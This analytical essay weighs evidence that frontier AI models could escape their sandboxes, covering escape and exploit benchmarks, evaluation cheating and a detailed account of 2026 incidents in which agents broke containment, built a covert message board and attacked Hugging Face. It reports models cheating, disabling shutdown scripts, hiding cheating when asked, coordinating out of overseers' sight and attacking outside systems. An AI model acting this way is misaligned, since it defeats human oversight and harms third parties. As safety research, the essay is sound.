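The conditions for escape probably aren't independent, because several of them share causes. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained their models to get better at hacking. Palisade Research had expected that training models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards success, would make them more inclined to get past obstacles even against people's wishes. Its experiments fitted that expectation, as some models cheated at chess by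 tampering with the game and some disabled the script meant to shut them down. Such training could raise both a model's skill and its inclination to use it. In the Hugging Face case, an expert named Woodward told Scientific American that the agent's methods were not wholly new, but that it stood out for combining several flaws and continuing into a live system. Such persistence would help a model both get out and stay out.

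In another invented example, there is a 50% chance that training produces highly capable, relentless models. If it does, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise taken alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four figures gives about 6%. But the chance that all four are true is about 33%, more than five times as high. Asking how likely each premise is given that the earlier ones are true avoids this error. For instance, the chance of staying out should be estimated for a model that has already defeated a real sandbox, since such a model is much more capable than average.

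The premises can also be negatively correlated. A model that breaks out only to find the answers to a test may have no reason to stay free once it has them. The most believable version of the third premise, in which the model is just pursuing its task, might therefore make the fourth less likely. But Ladish remarked that the agents got out before they had a plan, and a model that seeks access because it is generally useful would have more reason to keep it.

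A small product may also not be reassuring because runs are repeated. Suppose the chance of a breakout in any one run is 1 in 10,000. Over 20,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. A developer that runs agents on a large scale can't ignore a risk just because it is negligible in each run.

But runs of the same model in the same sandbox are not fully independent. The 1-in-10,000 figure might be an average. Perhaps one sandbox in ten has a flaw that the model finds once in 1,000 runs, and the other nine have none that it can find. Then 20,000 runs in one randomly chosen sandbox would give only about a 10% chance of a breakout, because nine times in ten the sandbox would have no flaw the model could find. Developers can also repair a flaw after the first breakout, if they notice it. Repairing the flaw would not undo a full escape, which by definition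 they could not readily end.

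## What security challenges measure

The argument's first premise is that security challenges measure a real skill at breaching barriers. SandboxEscapeBench measures this skill most directly, because each task requires a model to escape from a container. In the first results, from March 2026, models escaped from badly configured containers but failed the hardest tasks. An update soon afterwards reported that one new model had solved all 18 tasks.

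### The first results on SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues graded the 18 tasks from 1 to 5. A grade 1 task contains an obvious configuration mistake that a security professional could exploit in under ten minutes. A grade 5 task contains a complicated flaw in the kernel or in the software that runs containers, which would take one to two hours to exploit. Seven tasks are grade 3, two are grade 4, and there are three at each of the other grades. Two more experts graded the tasks independently. Each pair of experts agreed on only 9 to 11 tasks, but they never differed by more than two grades, so the grades are a reasonable guide to which tasks are harder.

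The instructions made the task easier than a real escape would be, because they gave the flag's location and allowed the model to do anything necessary to get it. Each model had up to 90 runs, five per task.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in about half their runs. Both succeeded almost always at grades 1 and 2, in 40% of runs at grade 3 and never at grades 4 and 5. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, partly because it abandoned so many. Smaller models often managed the simplest escapes but did much worse when they had to adapt a known attack or carry out several steps in order. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, succeeded in 18% of runs.

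According to AISI, mistakes like those in the easy tasks often arise in developers' tools, improvised test systems and early versions of agents. A model that reliably exploits them could get out of some containers that people actually use.

Models also can't raise their scores by falsely claiming success, because only the exact flag counts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrongly claimed to have escaped in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 incorrect flags per run.

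### The effect of budgets and hints

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size required more additional tokens than the last.

This pattern is an average over very different tasks. In some tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the model had to do a minimum amount of work and would almost never have succeeded with a smaller budget. In others, successful runs varied widely in length, so several short attempts might work better than one long one. A score therefore depends on the token budget and the number of attempts as well as the model. A developer who tests with a small budget and then lets agents run for days has not measured what those agents will be able to do.

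Marchand and colleagues also repeated the tasks with a hint that revealed the weakness, which separates the skill of using a weakness from the skill of finding it. The hint helped both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness seems to have been the main difficulty early in a run. With larger budgets, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks with the hint, while GPT-5 did about as well without it. They suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about its environment while searching, and that the hint may have cut this search short.

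The results without hints are more relevant to escape, since nobody would tell an escaping model where to look. GPT-5's results suggest that a model with enough tokens can make up for much of that missing information on tasks of this kind.

### Saturation within five months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every task on SandboxEscapeBench at least once, including those at grades 4 and 5, and failed 14 of its 90 runs. The table below gives results from both rounds. The figures for the three newer models are calculated from their failed runs.

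| Model | Tokens allowed per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens per run. Since larger budgets help, part of the rise between the two rounds may be due to the budget rather than better models.

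In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more. Crashes also accounted for 20 of the 31 failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 of the 32 failures of GPT-5.5. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. This is reasonable if somebody is watching, but a crash doesn't show that the model was unable to escape, and the model may have been close to succeeding. The crashes also make it hard to tell whether the newer models had reached the limit of their ability on the harder tasks, where extra tokens eventually stopped helping.

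The paper gives two figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%, and does not explain the difference. The lower figure fits 44 successes in 90 runs. The higher one fits 10 of the 18 tasks solved at least once, and it appears beside Mythos Preview's 100%, which counts tasks this way. Both figures are probably right but measure different things. If so, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 56% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Mythos Preview, and the share of successful runs rose from 49% to 84%.

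Which measure to use depends on what happens after a failure. A model that succeeds in 20% of its runs has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. The 67% figure is the better guide to the risk if the model can fail unnoticed and try again, but the 20% figure is more informative if the first failure would lead people to shut the model down.

Older tests took longer to become too easy. Marchand and colleagues cite figures from the testing company Irregular showing that the top score on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, rose from about 10% to 82% in roughly 18 months. They also cite AISI's finding that success on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 10% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. By the spring of 2026, tests of exploitation, the skill of turning a software flaw into a working attack, had also become too easy. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop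 exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure the model's skill.

The earlier passes are still valid, but because the public version of SandboxEscapeBench is saturated, it can no longer measure how far a new model exceeds Mythos Preview. Its hardest problems are ones that an expert could solve in about two hours. AISI has kept some tasks private, which at least prevents models from learning the answers to those tasks from the public release.

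### Known flaws and remembered solutions

All the successful breakouts in the first round used publicly known flaws. Working attacks on some of these flaws have been public for years, and the models may have seen them in training. A sceptic could therefore say that the benchmark measures memory more than skill.

Live competitions partly solve the problem of memorisation, because their organisers write new challenges whose solutions a model cannot have memorised. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), a study by Palisade Research, reports GPT-5's results in three of these competitions. In the one with the strongest field, GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, between teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two.

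The study is good evidence of general problem-solving skill in GPT-5, a model that is now several generations old, but only indirect evidence of skill at breaching barriers. GPT-5 solved ten challenges in all, but the researchers gave it the challenges and showed it the error message when its solution was wrong. None of the three hard challenges that Reworr and colleagues describe in detail involved getting out of a sandbox. Two were code-breaking problems, and the third required GPT-5 to control a simulated power supply. In late 2025, they wrote that AI systems still needed human guidance to combine separate attacks into a full operation.

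Another test, ExploitBench, comes closer. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it from 41 flaws, since repaired, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 has an internal sandbox to limit the damage from such flaws. ExploitBench checks for 16 separate abilities rather than giving a single pass or fail, and the last is full control of the V8 program. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. They work for Anthropic, but Lee and Brumley verified the results.

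In one of these cases, Mythos Preview used a plan of attack that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee wrote that the model carried it out without any public information on the technique. A single case can't show how often models do this, but this one is hard to explain by memorization alone.

These results support a limited version of the first premise. The best models can find and use known kinds of weakness in an undefended container, and they can sometimes work out attacks that nobody has published. But a test with a planted weakness cannot show how often real sandboxes have weaknesses.

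### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they attacked Hugging Face. The test uses 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system. For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, ExploitGym includes tasks that may have no solution.

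Exploiting a flaw can take much more than triggering it. An input that only crashes a program does not give an attacker control. To get the flag, the agent has to use the flaw to run commands it isn't authorized to run, because the flag is stored where only such commands can reach it. In the main experiment, each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with the standard security defences switched off.

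A run counts as a success only if the model gets the flag and a second AI agent, after reading the record of the run, judges that the attack used the specified flaw. The researchers tested two versions of this judge on 58 runs that people had labelled. One agreed with the human labels on all 58 and the other on 56.

| Model | Flags obtained | Flags obtained through the specified flaw |
|---|---|---|
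| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |

ExploitGym scores from May 2026 were far below the maximum, and they reveal differences between models that SandboxEscapeBench does not. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had similar success rates on SandboxEscapeBench, but GPT-5.5 used the specified flaw eight times as often on ExploitGym.

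When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A short test can therefore underestimate the strongest models the most, and those are the models whose ability to escape is most concerning.

As in other tests of maximum ability, the scores come from models with reduced safeguards. When GPT-5.5 was given the standard instructions with OpenAI's usual filters switched back on, it made no progress towards an attack on any task. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it took any action. This is evidence that the filters work against an open request to attack something.

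Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every task, because producing one is difficult even for experts. Some flaws may only crash a program, which would make those tasks impossible at any skill level. The blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. That would leave 30 to 40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, impossible as specified. The impossible share would probably be higher with the defences on.

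Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of all the tasks but, by this estimate, between 25% and 29% of those that are probably solvable. A model could solve every solvable task and still get a score that looks mediocre. Testers would find it hard to tell when that had happened, since nobody knows exactly which tasks are impossible.

METR calls a task impossible when nobody could attack the target through the specified flaw, even if there might be other ways to get the flag. Such tasks make the test more realistic in one way, because a real sandbox may have no way out. But they also create an odd incentive, because an agent can only give up, keep trying without success or look for a route that the rules exclude.

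### Cheating in security tests

Models also break the rules on tasks that are possible to solve. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its security tests, although AISI had not prompted any of them to do so. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. The definition does not refer to intent.

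CyberScoop lists the five models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and counted the attempts. The monitor may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as minimums.

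More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI takes this to mean that how a developer trains a model strongly affects how often it cheats. To cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for the answer, and attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they did not always admit to it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI says the models may have misunderstood the rules, since they often called the action permitted. But in some runs, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the action would be cheating, and then took it.

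These are attempts to cheat, and a failed attempt doesn't raise a score. AISI also reviews the records by hand before publishing results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected them. But when CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its past records, it found successful cheating, including by models that used the internet to find written solutions to capture-the-flag challenges. A high score is therefore much better evidence if someone has read the record of how the model obtained it.

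Cheating probably does not explain most of the success described above. Marchand and colleagues checked successful SandboxEscapeBench runs for unintended routes, and ExploitGym's judge excludes such routes. It is harder to say whether they should always be excluded.

### What an unintended route is evidence of

A model that passes a security challenge by finding a written solution online has shown that it can search the internet. Testers should discard the pass because it doesn't show whether the model could have breached the barrier itself.

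Getting the flag through another flaw in the same target is different. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview got 69 of its flags this way and GPT-5.5 got 90. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and found that the agent most often came across a more useful flaw while studying the one it was given. Less often, it decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for others.

Wang and colleagues do not count these flags as successes because they want to compare models on the same problem, and because a company may need to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. But an agent trying to leave a sandbox could use any flaw it found. The total number of flags may be the better measure of that ability, and it puts GPT-5.5 much closer to Mythos Preview (210 against 226) than the official score does (120 against 157). The total probably overstates the agents' skill somewhat, because the targets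 are old versions of public software and the agents may already have known about some of the software's other flaws.

The four unintended routes on SandboxEscapeBench are evidence about how people build sandboxes as well as about what models can do. In two of them, models logged in to the machine outside the container with default login details that the builders had not changed. This took little skill, but it would have worked just as well on a real system with the same mistake. In the other two, models attacked an old kernel through a different flaw from the planted one. In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 did so even though a folder it could read contained a ready-made program for attacking the planted flaw. AISI comments that gaps easily appear in container setups even when security-conscious teams design them.

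A more worrying case occurred in one of AISI's own tests, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

That run does not measure skill, because the task had no solution. It is also weak evidence that the model could breach a well-built barrier, since this one held. But the model attacked a real system outside the exercise, and a score of zero on the task would not have revealed that.

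## Whether the skill carries over to defended systems

The second premise is that skill at security challenges carries over to the barriers developers rely on to contain their models. In late 2026, two OpenAI models broke through a well-secured practice network that had automated defences and no deliberately planted way in. But nobody was monitoring the network, and attacking a network is a different task from escaping a well-built sandbox.

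### What a real barrier has that a challenge lacks

Unlike a challenge, a real barrier may have no exploitable weakness. Real systems also tend to have several barriers, so an attacker who gets through the first may face a second of a different kind. Their owners install updates, which can fix a flaw that existed when the model's training data was collected.

A real system may also raise an alarm after a failed attempt, and someone could then stop the model and repair the hole. Even a small chance of being stopped matters in a long attack. If there were a 5% chance at each step that somebody would notice and end the attack, a 32-step attack would have only about a 19% chance of finishing, even if the model made no mistakes. With a 1% chance at each step, it would have about a 72% chance. But alarms only help if people respond in time, and OpenAI took its first containment measures more than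 a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

Some real barriers are no stronger than those in tests. For example, some developers restrict an agent with a list of forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a study in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Depending on the type of workaround, 69% to 98.6% of the lists failed. The survey also reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin, a 2026 hacking competition, demonstrated real flaws in three popular coding agents. This shows that the software around agents has flaws nobody planted, but it doesn't show that an agent could get out, because the contestants attacked from outside.

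AISI's tests have gradually come to include more features of a real barrier:

| | SandboxEscapeBench | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One container | A small, weakly defended company network | A well-secured company network |
| Planted weakness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several machines to get through | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated defences | No | No | Yes |
| People who respond to an attack | No | No | No |

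### From single tasks to whole networks

The Last Ones and Zero Energy are cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in a later round, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10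 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be due to chance.

Scores on single tasks predict these results only roughly. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level challenges but, in the same evaluation, failed to finish The Last Ones in most attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same success rate on SandboxEscapeBench, but only GPT-5.5 ever finished the range.

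AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two more examples from models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

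So some of the skill does not carry over from single tasks to networks, even undefended ones. After the first round, AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The planted route also limited the test, and this limitation is common. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises other tests of what agents do after breaking in for using small networks and fixed attack paths.

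### A network with no planted way in

AISI built the Zero Energy range without the planted route. It spent five months on the work with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them a starting machine but no login details for the network.

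AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so the two newer models were reliable. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but a more typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

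How the models succeeded matters as much as their score. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the secured services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A model that can do this kind of research has some chance against a barrier with no known weakness, while one that can only repeat known attacks will struggle.

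The result has several limits. A configuration mistake by AISI let the models reach more internal systems at the start than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started with a foothold in the network, and that AISI plans to test attacks with and without one separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which Thesis9 points out gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

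The head start weakens the result as evidence about hackers on the internet more than as evidence about escape, because developers already let agents run commands inside their sandboxes. The mistake is another example of experts leaving an unintended gap, as AISI did when it built SandboxEscapeBench.

AISI tested the models with their security safeguards switched off, so the results don't show how the public versions would behave. These safeguards mostly deal with harmful requests from users. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals are useful against criminal users, but the refusal rate doesn't show what a model would do when a barrier blocks its own task.

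### Flaws that nobody knew about

A model facing a barrier with no known weakness may need to find a zero-day, a flaw nobody knew about. Models have been doing this since at least 2024, when an AI agent found one in SQLite, a widely used database program. Marchand and colleagues cite this case and a later test, CyberGym, which used 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agents in that test also found 34 zero-days. The discoveries in both cases are described as autonomous, but people had built the agents and chosen the software for them to examine.

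Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives more recent figures. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware and use them to reach a set goal.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so Irregular's levels don't match how difficult the tasks are for this model. But the results show a large improvement on real products, and a level that neither model could reach.

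Irregular also gave 22 short, well-defined challenges to GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 of them at least once. This is close to a direct comparison between challenges and real systems, and the model did much better on the challenges. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a short challenge counted as solved after a single success. To find out how well challenge scores predict success against real defences, researchers would need to test many models on both and check whether the rankings agree. Irregular's comparison covers two models, and finding a flaw in a product is not the same as using it against an organisation that is watching for attacks.

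Familiarity with older flaws may also raise scores. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder. In either case, the original score overstates how well the model would do against up-to-date software.

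People often do much of the work when models look for weaknesses in a working system. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, but its engineering, security and cyber teams ran the search. An escaping model would not have that help. Zero Energy is better evidence of what models can do alone, since its models had no human help.

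AI also helps the people who maintain barriers. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. That figure counts all fixes, whether or not AI found the flaws, and most kernel flaws would probably not let a program escape a container. Still, a developer who is slow to update leaves an agent many more known flaws to try.

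### Containers and stronger isolation

Marchand and colleagues report that the NCSC advises against relying on an ordinary container alone. Containers share the host's kernel, which usually exposes more code to attack than a hypervisor does. *MID 015*, a guide for device designers published by the US research organisation MITRE, gives this as the reason experts generally consider containers the weaker form of isolation. Marchand and colleagues also cite surveys listing more than 200 documented weaknesses in container software and the systems around it.

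The NCSC's guidance on AI agents ranks ways to isolate them, from running alongside other work with no isolation to running on dedicated hardware, according to the technology news site DIGIT. It also ranks limits on network access, from no restrictions to no external access and a locally hosted model. The guidance recommends blocking network access by default and allowing only the connections an agent needs. It warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls and escape. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should monitor agents in real time, be able to intervene, and give each agent only the login details its task requires, preferably ones that expire soon.

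A model that escapes a container has beaten a barrier that security experts already advised against relying on. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't measure how the same model would do against a hypervisor, because Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes, along with attacks on hardware and attempts to persuade the people in charge. The 39 papers reviewed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* almost never compare different kinds of isolation on the same test, so there is no reliable way to estimate a model's success rate against one kind from its success rate against another.

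Success against containers is still some evidence about hypervisors, since the same research skills help find flaws in both. A model may also not need to defeat the hypervisor. If the sandbox has a network connection, a badly secured service at the other end could be an easier way out. Zero Energy is more relevant to that kind of escape than SandboxEscapeBench, because it tests whether a model can get from one machine to others it should not be able to control.

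### Missing defenders and small budgets

Security professionals object that tests without defenders overstate what models can do. AISI agrees that its earlier ranges were easier targets than real systems. The Zero Energy range partly addresses the objection because it had automated protection, but it had no security team, so its results can't show whether the models would have avoided detection.

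*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests the objection by adding AI defenders that secure the network, watch for intruders and respond to attacks as they happen. Attackers then succeeded in 0% to 55% of attempts, depending on the scenario, and the defenders stopped every attack in several set-ups. Because the defenders also secured the network, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from detecting attacks. They suggest that a score on an undefended range can greatly overstate how well a model would do against a defended system, though a 55% success rate would still concern a developer.

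Real organisations may find it hard to defend themselves this way. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Many systems are also poorly defended. In most of the summer 2026 cases where models reached real systems during security tests, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

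Criminals' use of AI shows the same pattern. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of them exploited a new weakness, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). AI agents directed by people can clearly break into weakly defended organisations. The attacks are much weaker evidence about whether these agents can break into well-defended ones, because attackers have little reason to choose a hard target when easy ones are available.

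Tests can also understate what models can do. The consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model by itself "materially understates the risk", because the danger comes from the model together with its tools, the program that runs it and the freedom it has. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it benefits if clients take the threat seriously, but AISI makes a similar point. It calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so many attackers could afford to go further.

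Both sides can be right, because tests without defenders overstate what a model could do against a defended system, while tests with small budgets understate it. These errors may not cancel out, since their sizes are unknown and depend on who is attacking. A criminal group can give a model better tools and guide it when it gets stuck. An agent trying to leave its sandbox would usually have no human guidance and only the tools its developer gave it or ones it could build, but it might have a very large budget if its developer lets it work for days on a difficult task. For predicting escape, small test budgets are therefore a more serious problem than the lack of human help in tests, and the lack of defenders matters only to the extent that the developer monitors the agent.

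## The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents got online from several test environments and attacked other organisations. These incidents are evidence about the second premise from outside any benchmark, but the strength of that evidence depends on the barriers the agents faced. OpenAI's agents defeated a real barrier before they attacked Hugging Face. In most of the other cases, people had left the internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose, and the agents only had to use it.

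### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that could download software packages from the internet. Although OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, many used the same copy of the service with the same login details.

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not download. It tried to get online by attacking the package service. It failed, but left a file on the service. On May 12, another agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, so the service became an unsanctioned message board. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet.

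A month later, on June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service. They used it so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. OpenAI's responders found signs of the takeover the next day and took the service offline. They blocked the flaw, removed the shared login details from new work and had a rebuilt version running on July 6. The rebuild also wiped the message board, though that wasn't its purpose. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7.

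The repair held for less than two days. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, and by that evening they had a new message board. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from that day on. About 1,200 of them used the board between July 8 and July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored its tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

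On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents began to run their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 server processes in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

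Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents, and on July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert pointed to unusual activity around the package service. The same day, agents running on another unreleased model gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research machines. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion with its agents on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and told the public on July 21.

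Understanding AI credits Hugging Face with stopping the attack, but METR attributes its end to many agents reaching the end of their runs and finding nothing useful about the scoring.

Shutting down the models also took time. To switch a model off completely, a developer has to know everywhere it is running. By July 23, OpenAI had stopped all the work it knew of that used the main model's family, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29.

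### Which of the barriers failed, and why

Some barriers failed because of flaws that nobody knew about. The agents found several in the package service, a commercial product that other companies also use, and at least two more in Hugging Face's systems. These discoveries are the strongest evidence from the incidents that skill at security challenges carries over to real barriers, because nobody had planted the flaws and the agents had no assurance that any existed.

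On July 9, two of the agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out through the package service instead, so it did not have to break through the hypervisor.

In another failure, on July 19, agents noticed that their machine's kernel had a recently published weakness, adapted a public attack and broke out of a container. SandboxEscapeBench tests something close to this, which suggests that the benchmark is relevant to real systems. An up-to-date kernel would presumably have stopped this attack.

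OpenAI's own design choices made all of this easier. Thousands of agents shared a service that let them communicate, and its internet connection let them reach outside systems. The takeover in June began with the shared login details. OpenAI had also turned off the filters it uses for customers, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That finding benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had since improved its monitors' ability to detect behaviour it already knew about.

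OpenAI also missed at least three warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to communicate. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found the takeover of the service, but those leading the response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed two days later.

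Understanding AI, reporting on an August talk by OpenAI, described the company as "completely oblivious" for most of the two months before the attack. OpenAI's later, more specific reports are in some ways less flattering, because they show that some employees had seen the problem but the company did not act on what they saw.

Several barriers did hold. The agents took over a Modal customer's application, which required no login, but Modal, a cloud platform, says its own platform and isolation were not compromised. Hugging Face's access rules blocked some of the wider requests that one GPT-5.6 Sol agent made. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went into use. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

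In one case, luck may have mattered more than any barrier. Agents replaced a trusted item in the package service's store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it, but its systems could have run it automatically if they had restarted the relevant part of the test.

### How much skill the OpenAI case shows

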